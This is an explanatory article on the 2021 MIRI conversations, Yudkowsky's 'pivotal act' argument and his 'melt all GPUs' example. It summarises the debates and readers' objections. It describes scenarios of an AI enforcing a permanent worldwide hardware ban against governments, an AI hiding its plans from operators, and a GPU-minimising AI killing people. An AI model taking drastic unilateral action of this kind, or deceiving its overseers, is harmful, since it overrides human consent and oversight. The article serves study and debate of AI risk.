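# Pivotal acts in the 2021 MIRI conversations and the "melt all GPUs" example

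## What were the 2021 MIRI conversations?

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are chat logs in which AI researchers debate how hard it would be to survive the arrival of very powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the chats between September and November 2021 and had posted nearly 200,000 words of them by the end of February 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and had written about the dangers of AI for about twenty years, took part in most of them. He argued that the first people to build such an AI would have to use it for one drastic act that would stop everyone else from building a lethal one, and he used "melt all GPUs" (the chips that AI systems run on) as a stand-in for that act. Most of the other participants disagreed with him, though on different points.

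### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and act across about as wide a range of domains as humans can. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty is in aligning these more capable systems, because builders can catch and correct a weaker system's mistakes, but in 2021 nobody knew how to do that with a system that could outwit them.

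The speakers used "pivotal act" to mean an action with AI that stops anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. Curing cancer with AI would not count, because it would not stop anyone from building such an AI. Yudkowsky had defined the phrase in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, as any action that would make a large positive difference a billion years later.

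The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build a world-destroying AI and nothing reliably prevents it. A successful pivotal act would end this period. The definition leaves open whether something less dramatic, such as a treaty that countries kept, could also end it, and a good part of the argument in the logs is about this question.

### Who took part, and why

Three of the speakers, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, worked at MIRI. Soares ran the institute and moderated the early chats, and Bensinger edited the logs. MIRI's page introducing the series lists the affiliations of the main outside speakers. Rohin Shah worked at DeepMind, Google's London AI lab. Paul Christiano had recently founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded much of the field. Carl Shulman worked at Oxford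 University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Richard Ngo, who did most of the arguing in the early logs, had joined OpenAI by the time they came out.

A few others mostly added comments. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had become one of the field's main donors. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, posted a proposal that November for measuring the alignment of existing models.

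Everyone on this list already took the danger seriously. In his first substantive message, Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs "seems very difficult", but he doubted that people would have to face the problem in that form. Yudkowsky was therefore debating people who shared many of his premises, and nobody in the logs argues that the danger is fanciful.

MIRI created several Discord chat channels to work through long-running disagreements. Yudkowsky opened the first chat, on 5 September, by saying that alignment is "really actually quite extremely difficult", that some people seemed not to think so, and that he hoped they could settle it that day. Three days later, he told Ngo that he did not know whether the exchange would help, but that trying it seemed better than "to go on saying nothing".

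Ngo and Yudkowsky typed in stretches of about ninety minutes with a break between them. Soares kept time and pointed out possible cruxes, meaning points that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about them. When he suspected that the two were talking past each other, he asked Ngo to paraphrase Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo wrote a summary in a shared document after each of the first two sessions, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording of both. One substantive correction concerned Ngo's statement that existing alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up, since he was describing where current efforts were heading and not an inevitable failure. Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

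### Publication and dates

*2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger with editing and posting the series, and Matthew Graves with helping on the formatting. The editors fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, and moved some messages so that replies followed what they answered. They removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to appear. MIRI posted the logs on its blog, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, and the Effective Altruism Forum.

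Four days before the first log, MIRI (2021) posted a separate chat from early September between Yudkowsky and anonymous participants. In it, Yudkowsky said he saw almost no progress on alignment and had no promising idea for changing that. People who read the posts in order therefore encountered his pessimism before the debate with Ngo, but without much of the reasoning behind it.

These are the exchanges that bear most directly on pivotal acts.

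| Date of exchange | Log | What the speakers discussed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 September 2021 | Alignment difficulty | Ngo asks Yudkowsky whether less dangerous uses of AI could be enough | 15 November 2021 |
| 14 September 2021 | Capability gains | Ngo doubts how much Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence predicts; Yudkowsky expects governments to respond badly | 18 November 2021 |
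| 18–20 September 2021 | AGI cognition | Tallinn asks how an AI might come to hide its plans; Soares restates Ngo's critique | Between 23 November and 31 December 2021 |
| 25 September 2021 | Ngo's written case | Ngo sets out his own view, including what governments might manage | By 28 February 2022 |
| 4 October 2021 | Scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | Ngo and Yudkowsky finish their argument | 21 February 2022 |
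| 6–14 November 2021 | Alignment failures | Shah and Yudkowsky discuss why alignment might generalise less readily than ability | 28 February 2022 |
| 2 March 2022 | Public question thread | Five of the speakers answer readers | Opened by 28 February 2022 |

The November dates come from the LessWrong listing at GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative site for reading the forum, and the October log's date comes from GreaterWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page. Sources conflict on the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022). The MIRI blog dates it 2 March, but according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), sent on 1 March, MIRI released the final posts the day before, so 28 February is the better date. Ngo's written case is among those final posts and is not listed in MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021).

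Meanwhile, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how abruptly AI would advance. The argument began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky responded live to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. MIRI (2021) posted the log of that discussion on 22 November.

Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky returned for the closing question thread. MIRI's announcement, *AI views and disagreements AMA*, said they were speaking for themselves and not their employers. One reader in MIRI's thread cited LessWrong's count of 198,846 words for the series and asked whether anyone planned to invest in a summary. The person who had written the short blurbs on MIRI's index page did not, but hoped others would, and preferred detailed partial summaries to a shallow complete one.

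### The AI of 2021

The conversations took place about a year before ChatGPT's release, and the language model that Ngo and Yudkowsky kept coming back to was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, mostly from the internet. It could produce passable prose, answer questions and do a fair number of small reasoning tasks that it had not been separately trained for. But it lost coherence over long stretches of text, and on 5 September Ngo used it as his model for an AI that reasons well for a few hours and then "forgets what it's doing".

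The two men disagreed about what kind of thing GPT-3 was. Yudkowsky described it as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", which he contrasted with the deeper reasoning that lets people carry a skill into unfamiliar territory. He suspected that enlarging the same design would not reach AGI. One of his reasons was that GPT-3 had no dial. With MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari, an operator can pay for a deeper search, whereas nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater depth, and Yudkowsky expected the lethal system to be one that grows more dangerous when somebody turns a dial up. (Language models did get such a dial later. From 2024 OpenAI and its competitors released models that do better on hard problems the longer they reason.)

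Ngo argued in his written case that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum, because a system that memorises enough patterns must start representing what they have in common. He said he had adopted this view after seeing the GPT models succeed, so it deserves less credit than a prediction would. Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns requires some abstraction, but doubted that GPT-like designs could keep going deeper until they matched people.

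Some evidence already fit poorly with a sharp line between shallow and deep. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to claim that a language model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without learning to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But he had seen from Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write code, that the two were "kinda awfully proximal". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had also argued that one design could learn many domains. GPT-3 generalised further, and from a simpler design, than even he had argued then.

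AlphaGo, the older landmark, was a DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. It combined neural networks, which proposed moves and judged positions, with a search through possible continuations. It could only play Go. Ngo pointed out that people had expected a series of tasks, from chess to the video game StarCraft, to need something close to general intelligence, but that each had been mastered by a program with no use outside its task. DeepMind had built AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, however slowly it won. In his exchange with Yudkowsky on 18 September, Tallinn suggested that an AI trying to take over might be slow for the same reason.

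AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had worked on this problem for about fifty years, and in a 2020 competition many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. It did not propose experiments and could not design a working molecular machine. In 2008 Yudkowsky had claimed that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and some people had doubted even that. On 8 September he conceded that he could not have predicted that a system much less general than a human would do it by 2021. The result does not refute him, since he had never said that only a superintelligence could do it, but it is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes limited AI can do a lot of science.

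Researchers could see little of how any of these systems worked internally. Yudkowsky told Tallinn that detecting an AI's thoughts about how its operators saw it would take far more transparency than anyone had into GPT-3. The field advanced while the logs were still being published. Christiano and Yudkowsky were soon discussing EfficientZero, which reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, and by February 2022 DeepMind had AlphaCode, which did well in programming competitions.

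### Yudkowsky's request, and the limits of the format

On 6 November, before publication, Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to summarise the first log with phrases like "Eliezer's main idea is". He wanted them to write "Eliezer replied that" or, for a scenario, to say that he had sketched it in a conversation in September 2021. He explained that what he says in a conversation depends on where the other person is stuck, so an observer who takes his most frequent topic for the foundation of his view will often be wrong. He told Ngo that he would have spent his time explaining different things if the AI scientist Yann LeCun had been running the effective altruism movement.

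Ngo's summaries had prompted some of this. Where Ngo wrote that "the core concept" people failed to grasp was consequentialism (in these logs, choosing outputs by searching for those that lead to a given outcome), Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a". Ngo reasonably replied that he had stressed consequentialism because it kept coming up, and one thought experiment because Yudkowsky had said that he came to understand the idea through a similar one.

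The request is reasonable, but a reader who follows it often cannot tell which of Yudkowsky's replies his conclusion depends on, even while knowing what he said and when. He sometimes made this clear. On 5 September he remarked that many people get their optimism by supposing that less dangerous uses of AI can save the world, and he called this "a big ol' crux of mine on priors".

Yudkowsky also admitted that he had come to the opening exchanges with guesses about where Ngo would be stuck and points to make about them, while Ngo had come with questions. When Ngo asked what types of AI he had in mind, Yudkowsky first described the mistakes people usually make about alignment, and got to the question several minutes later. He conceded in the November note that this looks evasive, and thought it would have gone better if both had stated their positions first. Ngo's views got more attention as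 the conversations went on. The second log started from his criticism of Yudkowsky's earlier work, and on 25 September he wrote down a positive case of his own, after spending much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views".

Because the conversations were to be published, Yudkowsky would not say what he thought GPT-3 lacked. He thought a correct and convincing list of the missing pieces would help people build AGI. This was consistent with his other beliefs, but it meant he was asking Ngo and everyone else to accept his conclusion about whether systems like GPT-3 could grow into AGI, one of the main points in dispute, without seeing the detailed model he said he had. Ngo asked him how they could make progress on the question without spreading dangerous information.

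Ngo was also reticent about geopolitics. At the end of the 8 September session, he explained that he felt less expert on it than on the nature of intelligence, and that claims about it were "more sensitive" for him to make in public. Soares offered to strike sensitive passages from the record. Yudkowsky was reluctant because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them, and suggested they "dance around things" if they could. So the first log has only a brief exchange on whether the United States and China could together keep AI under control. Ngo returned to the subject in his written case, where he tried to estimate how much effort governments would have to make, and called his figures "wild speculations".

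## What did "melt all GPUs" stand for?

Yudkowsky gave the example on 5 September 2021, in the log of his conversation with Ngo, while answering Ngo's question about what types of AI he had in mind. The pivotal act he described was to "build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." He immediately added that this was not the easiest such act to align, that "we should do some other thing instead", and that he had another act in mind, which he did not specify.

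Nanosystems are machines of molecular size, and nobody has built the kind he meant. They would have to copy themselves because no factory could make enough to cover a planet. After forty doublings, one machine becomes about a trillion. "Open-air" means that they would work outside the laboratory, among weather, bacteria, people and power lines. Restricting them to GPUs, as the bracketed "only" requires, is most of the alignment problem, because machines that can take apart a chip anywhere on Earth can also take apart many other things.

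A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for video games, but AI researchers adopted them because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which can be split up in much the same way. An ordinary processor (a CPU) can do the same calculations, but usually more slowly for the same money. Companies that train large models connect thousands of GPUs. According to *The Problem*, a later essay on why advanced AI is dangerous, giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs. Without these chips, people could still invent algorithms and run small experiments, but they would struggle to train anything on the scale of GPT-3.

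The sensible reading of "all GPUs" is any large collection of chips suited to training AI. Yudkowsky spoke of GPU "farms" when he discussed the example with readers that November. A literal reading would include the small GPUs in nearly every phone and laptop. These are often on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, so melting them would wreck most of the world's personal computers without doing much about AGI. A literal reading would also leave out TPUs, the chips Google designed for neural networks, which DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 2.

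### What the example was for

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he used "melt all GPUs" to talk about "the requisite power level". A sufficient act had to "flip the gameboard", changing the situation so much that the other AI builders could not carry on as before. A concrete example lets a listener ask whether a proposed use of AI would achieve as much.

Yudkowsky used the example this way in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that many clever-sounding alignment proposals turn out not to work when someone asks how they would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Either the system cannot do anything that powerful, or it can but would not be easy to align. For contrast, he imagined deploying GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thought this would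 be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

The example also shows why a pivotal act would be hard to practice. An AI can learn a board game by losing millions of times, but it can't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs because, as *AGI Ruin* puts it, "people will notice". Its abilities and its alignment would both have to carry over from safe, easily repeated training to something it had never done.

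Yudkowsky also said that the example was about as far outside the Overton window as the act it stood for. The Overton window is the range of policies that people can discuss in public without others dismissing them as extreme. In September 2021 he claimed that no sufficient act lay inside the Overton window of politics, or possibly even that of effective altruism, the movement that many of his readers belonged to. In *AGI Ruin* he later made the slightly narrower claim that all *known* pivotal acts lay outside the window, and he expected them to stay there. If he was right, a listener who rejects every shocking proposal has rejected everything that would work. The example illustrates this claim but is not evidence for it, because the fact that one shocking act would be enough does not show that every respectable act would fall short.

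Finally, the example let him avoid an argument he did not want to have. To anyone who said "How dare you?!" he could reply, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." As he explained the following year, he could say this because burning all GPUs was "a mild overestimate" of the necessary power. Otherwise it would be the minimal pivotal act and therefore the correct answer, and he could not disown it. But the overestimate had to be mild, or the example would no longer show how much power was needed.

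The example was excessive in how much alignment work it required. Yudkowsky said that melting GPUs "would require way too many aligned details", because the machines would operate in the full open world. Their builders would need them to behave correctly in every kind of situation they might meet, and could not list all of those situations in advance. A task in a closed space involves far fewer such situations. In the discussion that followed *AGI Ruin*, one defender of the example described the easier sort of task as getting an AI to think about physics within a small volume, output a few specific machines there, and leave the rest of the world alone.

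Yudkowsky's own preferred act may have been of this sort. A few minutes after giving the GPU example, he told Ngo that if humanity survived at all, he hoped it would be by running a superintelligence only in the regime of "engineering nanosystems", which he thought lethally dangerous but less so than the alternatives Ngo was raising. This suggests that the unnamed act also involved molecular machines, but not releasing them outdoors to find chips. This is a guess based on two remarks, and it leaves open what the machines would be for.

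### What it would take

Readers of the first log began working through the practical details in November 2021. Their questions were often better than the example warranted, since its author had already disavowed it.

The machines would have to find the GPUs. Large GPU farms are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, but a determined developer could spread the work over many ordinary computers. One reader asked what the machines would do about such projects, and how they would recognise a computer. He also asked whether the plan was to destroy everything capable of more than 10^15 calculations a second, "except humans, of course". Some estimates put the human brain at about that figure, and in 2021 it took a little more than three of Nvidia's best data-centre chips to reach it. He could not see why building an AI to do this would be dramatically easier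 than solving alignment.

The nanomachines would also have to spare everything else. In the comments, Yudkowsky described them surveying the whole surface of the Earth while avoiding bacteria and harming no humans or vital infrastructure. Sparing infrastructure is difficult because some of it runs on GPUs. A worse difficulty is how the AI directing the nanomachines understands its task. Another reader pointed out that people would object to the destruction of their GPUs, so a superintelligence that simply wanted as few GPUs as possible would do best by killing the people who might make more. That reader took this as a reason to think that one could not align an AI to melt GPUs. It is at least a reason to think that the AI's goal would have to be more complicated than "melt all GPUs".

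A reader in the thread suggested a cruder act that needed no AI: launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this was big, but he would not label it pivotal. A generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their algorithms until the surviving GPUs were enough for AGI, and the world would be back where it started. The reader objected that someone who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years should be delighted with a ten-year delay, which would multiply the time for solving alignment by five to twenty.

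Yudkowsky's standard was stricter. He wrote that nanomachines would count if they melted all the GPU farms and also stopped anyone from building a new system "with more than 1 networked GPU". That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", rather than cause a "brief spasmodic costly delay". On this reading, the act is a standing ban that the machines keep enforcing until somebody lifts it. The distinction makes sense because a pivotal act is meant to end the acute risk period, which would still be there after a delay. But the reader had a point. Ten years would be very valuable to anyone who expected researchers to use them well, and Yudkowsky's low opinion of delay came partly from seeing almost no progress on alignment.

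People would have a reason to evade a standing ban. Another participant noted that CPUs can do much of the same work, and recalled a paper, perhaps five years old and possibly by Intel employees, in which a CPU farm had kept up with the GPUs of its day. He also expected chip designers to study the nanomachines, work out how they recognized forbidden chips, and design an AI chip that fooled them. Enforcing the ban despite such countermoves might require destroying many more of the world's computers, which would do more damage to supply chains and everything else that depends on computing. The reply was that further moves might be necessary to preserve the act's effect, but that anyone who had got this far would be able to make them.

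This is probably true, and it changes the example, because an AI that can keep outwitting the world's chip designers for years is doing much more than melting hardware. In a later comment, which participants quoted when discussing *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky raised the threshold from more than one networked GPU to clusters larger than four. He also required the intervention to deal with existing governments and with the many interest groups who would try to shut the team down or build new clusters in hiding, so that it would "really actually save the world for an extended period of time".

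### Would anyone be in a position to do it?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had raised the political reaction in the comments under the first log. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government or a coalition of governments to back the team. If not, Dai expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate its AI as soon as the act took place, then force the team to use the AI for other goals.

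Yudkowsky replied that melting all GPUs "is indeed an unrealistic pivotal act—which is why I talk about it". He called it unrealistic because releasing nanomachines over the Earth is a huge alignment problem, larger than that of the least difficult pivotal act he could see. He also partly answered the worry about arrest. If an AI could safely direct machines to find and melt every GPU farm, it would probably not be much harder to have them melt other things, or to credibly threaten to, so a government would hesitate to raid such a team.

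He then conceded more than Dai had asked for. He wrote that even if alignment were already solved, he could see no socially realistic way to "get into this position" in a world much like today's.

"This position" means having the AI and the nanomachines and being free to use them, so the remark is about how a team could get there, not whether the act would work once it did. Yudkowsky allowed one possible route, which was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might suddenly make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He said that the sociological problem "looks a lot less impossible" than alignment, though he did not know how to solve it either. He still claimed that some pivotal act was necessary.

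The political half of the difficulty Yudkowsky admitted also applies to the unnamed act he preferred, not only to the example he had already disowned. By the time Dai asked whether the unnamed act had similar political problems, Yudkowsky had said that he could not see the owners of the big AI labs, or their local governments, knowingly going along with *any* pivotal act that someone carried out deliberately. (He did expect them to be comfortable turning up the dial on an AI until it destroyed the world, provided that this did not look deliberate.) He thought the unnamed act would reduce the alignment half of the difficulty.

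Dai still had doubts about Singapore. He thought many larger governments would want to seize the AI and the team, and that a small country that had just destroyed a lot of other people's valuable property would be under tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure. The reply was that Singapore would look less attractive to threaten if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. Dai had also suggested that Yudkowsky mention the political component of a "pivotal act" more often, because Dai had not previously realised there was one. He worried that someone might solve alignment by a miracle and the world might still be lost because nobody had been working on the easier political problem.

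The same argument continued in the comments on *AGI Ruin*, this time with Iceland as the small country. A reader objected that burning all GPUs seemed too weak. The authorities would treat it as terrorism, jail the people responsible, rebuild the chips and go on as before, and anything to do with AI safety would become taboo. A defender replied that an attempt that ended with the servers bombed or the researchers under arrest would have failed, so it would not be a pivotal act. This is correct by definition, but it does not make the act more achievable, and it means that "melt all GPUs" now includes withstanding every major military power.

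The reader accepted the definition but objected that an AI that could protect its team from commandos and missiles would surely have to understand people, and Yudkowsky had wanted to keep the first powerful systems away from modelling human psychology. The defender suggested that the team could avoid this need by moving out of reach, to the Moon or deep into the Earth's crust. He also thought it plausible that the world would give in to an overwhelming display of force for ten years or so, though he said he would feel much better about a plan that did not depend on this. None of these answers is absurd if one grants the nanotechnology, but each adds another large capability to the stand-in, which makes it look less and less like a measure of anything.

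### Was a stand-in a good idea?

In the discussion under *AGI Ruin*, the example did not reliably convey a level of power. The reader who first thought the act too weak had taken the phrase to mean a single round of destruction. After others explained that it meant suppressing GPUs permanently, even if governments resisted, he concluded that a team able to do that might almost as easily set up a permanent security service against dangerous AI, which he would count as victory. By the end he had partly accepted his opponent's view that the act was much easier than solving alignment in full, but he complained that it was "very badly described as merely 'melt the gpus'". His complaint seems right, because Yudkowsky meant the phrase to indicate a level of power, and careful readers who took it at face value inferred different levels.

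The example does settle some cases well. Persuasive chatbots and better theorem-provers plainly do not stop other people from building AGI merely by existing, and comparing them with GPU-melting makes this clear faster than a definition would. But the phrase is too vague to help with cases nearer the threshold, such as proposals that would delay other builders or stop most of them.

Yudkowsky called GPU-melting a mild overestimate, but readers who don't know which act he had in mind can't judge whether "mild" is accurate. If the unnamed act needs almost as much power, then he requires as much of the first AGI as he seems to. If it needs much less, people who hope to manage with a weaker system may be closer to his view than either side realised. Readers at the time also couldn't check that the unnamed act was easier to align, or suggest improvements to it. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky had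 a plan for telling the people who would benefit from knowing, or whether they should ask him privately.

Yudkowsky claimed in *AGI Ruin* that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning uses of AI that are weak enough to be safe and still strong enough to stop everyone else. A critic could refute this by producing one, and does not strictly need to know what Yudkowsky was keeping to himself. Critics could also argue about public candidates. Arbital's list of pivotal events included uploading human minds and running them at speeds closer to an AI's, and enhancing human intelligence well beyond its present limits. So the secrecy weakens Yudkowsky's suggestion that there is an easier way out more than it weakens his case that humanity needs one.

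Yudkowsky may also have overrated the diplomatic benefit. One reader, who described burning all GPUs as an act of war, doubted that people are calmed by hearing that the speaker only favours something similarly extreme, and asked whether this had "reassured a single concerned person, ever". Someone replied that it reassured them, because listeners in policy arguments tend to hear an example as a recommendation, and a layer of indirection makes it clearer that the discussion is theoretical. Both can be right. The indirection protects Yudkowsky from the charge of planning this particular act, but not from the wider charge that he thinks somebody should do something drastic to the rest of the world without its consent.

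It also leaves the risk that someone takes the phrase literally. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that a developer who had read "burn all GPUs" often enough might try it with an AI that was neither aligned nor capable enough to avoid catastrophic damage. The commenter added that the idea encourages a race, because any lab that fails to build AGI first must expect a rival to destroy its chips, and that it makes people who work on AI safety look like supervillains. Someone replied by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a narrower version in another discussion. On Alexander's version, nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that unexpectedly found itself able to stop all its rivals should perhaps do so, after weighing the chance that its own AI was unaligned against the danger of waiting. (The 2022 essay *Pivotal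 outcomes and pivotal processes* went further and argued for spreading the task over many people and institutions.)

The sceptical reader in the Iceland discussion interrupted his own argument twice to remind others that this was a thought experiment nobody was proposing to carry out, in case someone quoted a line out of context. A less shocking stand-in would not have needed the reminders, but it might also have led listeners to think that governments would readily allow the real act.

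In 2023 Yudkowsky publicly made a proposal about the hardware that he meant literally. His essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* called for shutting down all the large GPU clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for immediate multinational agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. The target is nearly the same as in 2021, but states would act openly and by agreement, without needing an aligned superintelligence.

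## Why did Yudkowsky think one drastic act was needed?

Ngo and Yudkowsky had been talking for nine minutes, on 5 September 2021, when Yudkowsky explained why somebody would have to do something as drastic as melting all GPUs. His reasoning depends on a deadline:

1. Once people can build AGI, they will before long be able to scale it up until it kills everyone.
2. From then on, in the best case, only a few actors will have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. While they are few, they can decide not to scale it up.
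3. After that, AGI will spread to many more actors, and one of them will scale it up.
4. Nothing that people can do without such an AI would prevent this.
5. So if humanity is to survive, the first holders must use their AI to prevent it, and must have aligned that AI well enough to do the job without killing everyone.

The last step of the argument is a conclusion about what survival would take. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to manage it. He commented on 9 September that, on its current course, humanity seemed "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving".

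Ngo asked what "cranking up the AGI" meant. Yudkowsky said it meant running the program with "larger bounds on the for loops, over more GPUs", which lets it repeat its calculations more times on more chips. This takes no insight, so someone who stole the code could do it without understanding the code.

Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible. He told Ngo that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that really work, could build a superintelligence to order, even one that believed 2 + 2 = 5. But he doubted that people without the textbook could get it right on the first dangerous attempt, and before the easier, lethal technology had spread. If they had another fifty years, much of his case for a drastic act would no longer hold.

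### Three months to two years

The window of three months to two years assumes that "a lot of other social difficulties got resolved". Yudkowsky gave no calculation for it, but his chat about AGI interventions with mostly anonymous participants the same month suggests where the two figures came from. He expected that if a lab kept publishing until its system would obviously scale to AGI, its rivals would already have nearly all the ingredients, and the next one would need only three more months of work. He allowed two years if the builder kept its technology from spreading.

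The length of the window therefore depends largely on secrecy. Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing, which earns them status and higher salaries. He wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep results secret, even from most of their colleagues, without missing promotions. He thought that if 150 people at a company knew the important ideas, the ideas would soon leak because some of those people would talk over a beer.

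In the scenario Yudkowsky expected, DeepMind gets AGI first. It could destroy the world by raising the limits on its program (premise 1), but as the only holder it can choose not to (premise 2). Unless China, France or someone else steals the code immediately, another lab has its own AGI about a year later. If that lab is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded earlier in 2021, Yudkowsky could imagine it holding back too. After about two years the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI lab and home hobbyists, while intelligence agencies steal copies from one another (premise 3). He did not think a few cooperating labs could stop this, or even a few major governments, unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it (premise 4). He could not see how the world would survive past that point.

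In another version, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives its copy to three French companies, and everybody dies. The story illustrates why every holder must show restraint. If each holder independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, ten holders would all hold back about 35 per cent of the time, and thirty about 4 per cent. (The figures are only an illustration, and real holders would watch and influence one another.) The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough to kill everyone, even if the other holders have well-behaved AGIs. Yudkowsky's premises need this assumption, though he did not state it separately.

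Yudkowsky made a separate estimate for the period before the window opens. He expected people to spend less than five years with roughly human-level AGI before they had AGI that would destroy the world if they turned it up. He was less sure of this than of some other things, but he thought it more likely than not that AI companies would be able to build a prototype self-driving car if they bothered, and that the world would end before anyone was allowed to sell one on the mass market. Christiano's disagreement with him about how gradual the approach to AGI would be also bears on this estimate.

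### The very safe rock

Ngo spent part of that first session suggesting ways to keep an AI limited, such as leaving it as forgetful as GPT-3 or having it answer questions without acting much in the world. Yudkowsky replied that this returned them to the question of what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened in this way, and said that if a rock could save the world, he could build Ngo "a very safe rock".

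Making an AI safe by making it weak is easy, but the weak AI still has to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A participant in the chat on AGI interventions proposed using AI only on well-specified problems, with human reviewers who understood why each action was good before they approved it. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs too weak to fool anyone could do plenty of things, such as generate pictures of cats, but he did not think any of those things would save the world. Human review would stop working before an AI became powerful enough to do that. An aligned AGI that built mature nanosystems would be powerful enough, for example, but reviewers could not keep it safe, because people cannot reliably tell what will come of a DNA sequence that codes for an unfamiliar protein.

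This is a dilemma only if an AI becomes too dangerous for the alignment techniques of the day before it is capable enough to stop everyone else. If it can stop everyone else first, there is a range of capability in which it is both safe and useful. Yudkowsky thought the danger came first, but he did not think every system above the danger level was equally bad. He wanted the least dangerous use of AI that would be sufficient. One tactic he mentioned was to limit how much the system could attend to at once, raise the limit slowly, and never raise it further than the problem required. He expected such tactics to reduce the danger without making the attempt safe.

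On 8 September, Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI would have to be noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering to be useful for a pivotal act. If human ability were enough, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive and doing the pivotal act with them. He could not think of anything that somebody "just barely smarter than a human" could do to change the situation, except build an aligned AI, which he had already tried to get people to do. This argument is reasonable for one person or a team the size of MIRI, but it is weaker for an AI of roughly human ability, because its owners could run thousands of copies day and night, and nobody has ever had a workforce like that.

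Another participant in the chat suggested that people design nanosystems as they would have without AI, and use AI only to speed up the steps they knew how to check. Yudkowsky replied that this approach would still be about fifty years of ordinary research from catching up when China ended the world with code stolen from DeepMind. He compared it to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car. He also doubted whether fast AI versions of slow human reasoning would be faithful to the original. But his first answer relies entirely on the leading labs losing their lead soon, so someone who expected them to keep it for decades would have no reason to accept it.

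In the closing question thread, a reader asked whether it might be easier to build a "semi-aligned" AGI, which would aim only for a less bad future. The reply was that such a system would be at least as hard to align as one built for a limited pivotal task, and that accepting a worse future would bring no benefit. So "aligned well enough" in step 5 means reliably doing one bounded job, not caring about people's interests to a passable degree.

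### "Builds in doom by default"

Near the end of the first session, Yudkowsky said that if the Earth really was doomed, he could spend the rest of his life arguing with people who knew too little to rule out success. He thought it might be wiser to ask them what they knew, rather than what they didn't know, that implied alignment should be doable. Ngo called this a fair point, but said the difficulty seemed to come from the structure of the pivotal-act framing, which "builds in doom by default".

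He did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that the framing assumes the world will end unless someone names an act that saves it. An optimist who sees many vague ways for things to turn out well must then choose one and defend it in detail, while a pessimist only has to find a flaw in it. Ngo had just admitted that his own ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific, and that he would mostly be saying "well we can't rule out that X happens".

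Yudkowsky replied that they could discuss the framing if Ngo thought it was a crux, but that it might be better to stick to one line of discussion. Ngo agreed to work within the framing for now, and said at the end of the session that he should think about which pivotal acts he would be willing to defend. The objection got no real answer that day, but it is a good objection to opening a debate with "What is your pivotal act?" That question takes for granted that AGI will soon be lethal when scaled up and that somebody will scale it up. People who accept both claims do owe an answer, but others can reasonably decline to name an act.

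### Is it just a failure to coordinate?

A participant in the chat on AGI interventions asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He said technical, because everybody would still die even if the social situation were vastly better. The participant replied that this sounded like a very large coordination problem, since humanity could not agree to refrain from building AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a humanity with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at a single hidden base, but he said Earth "was never going to go down that route".

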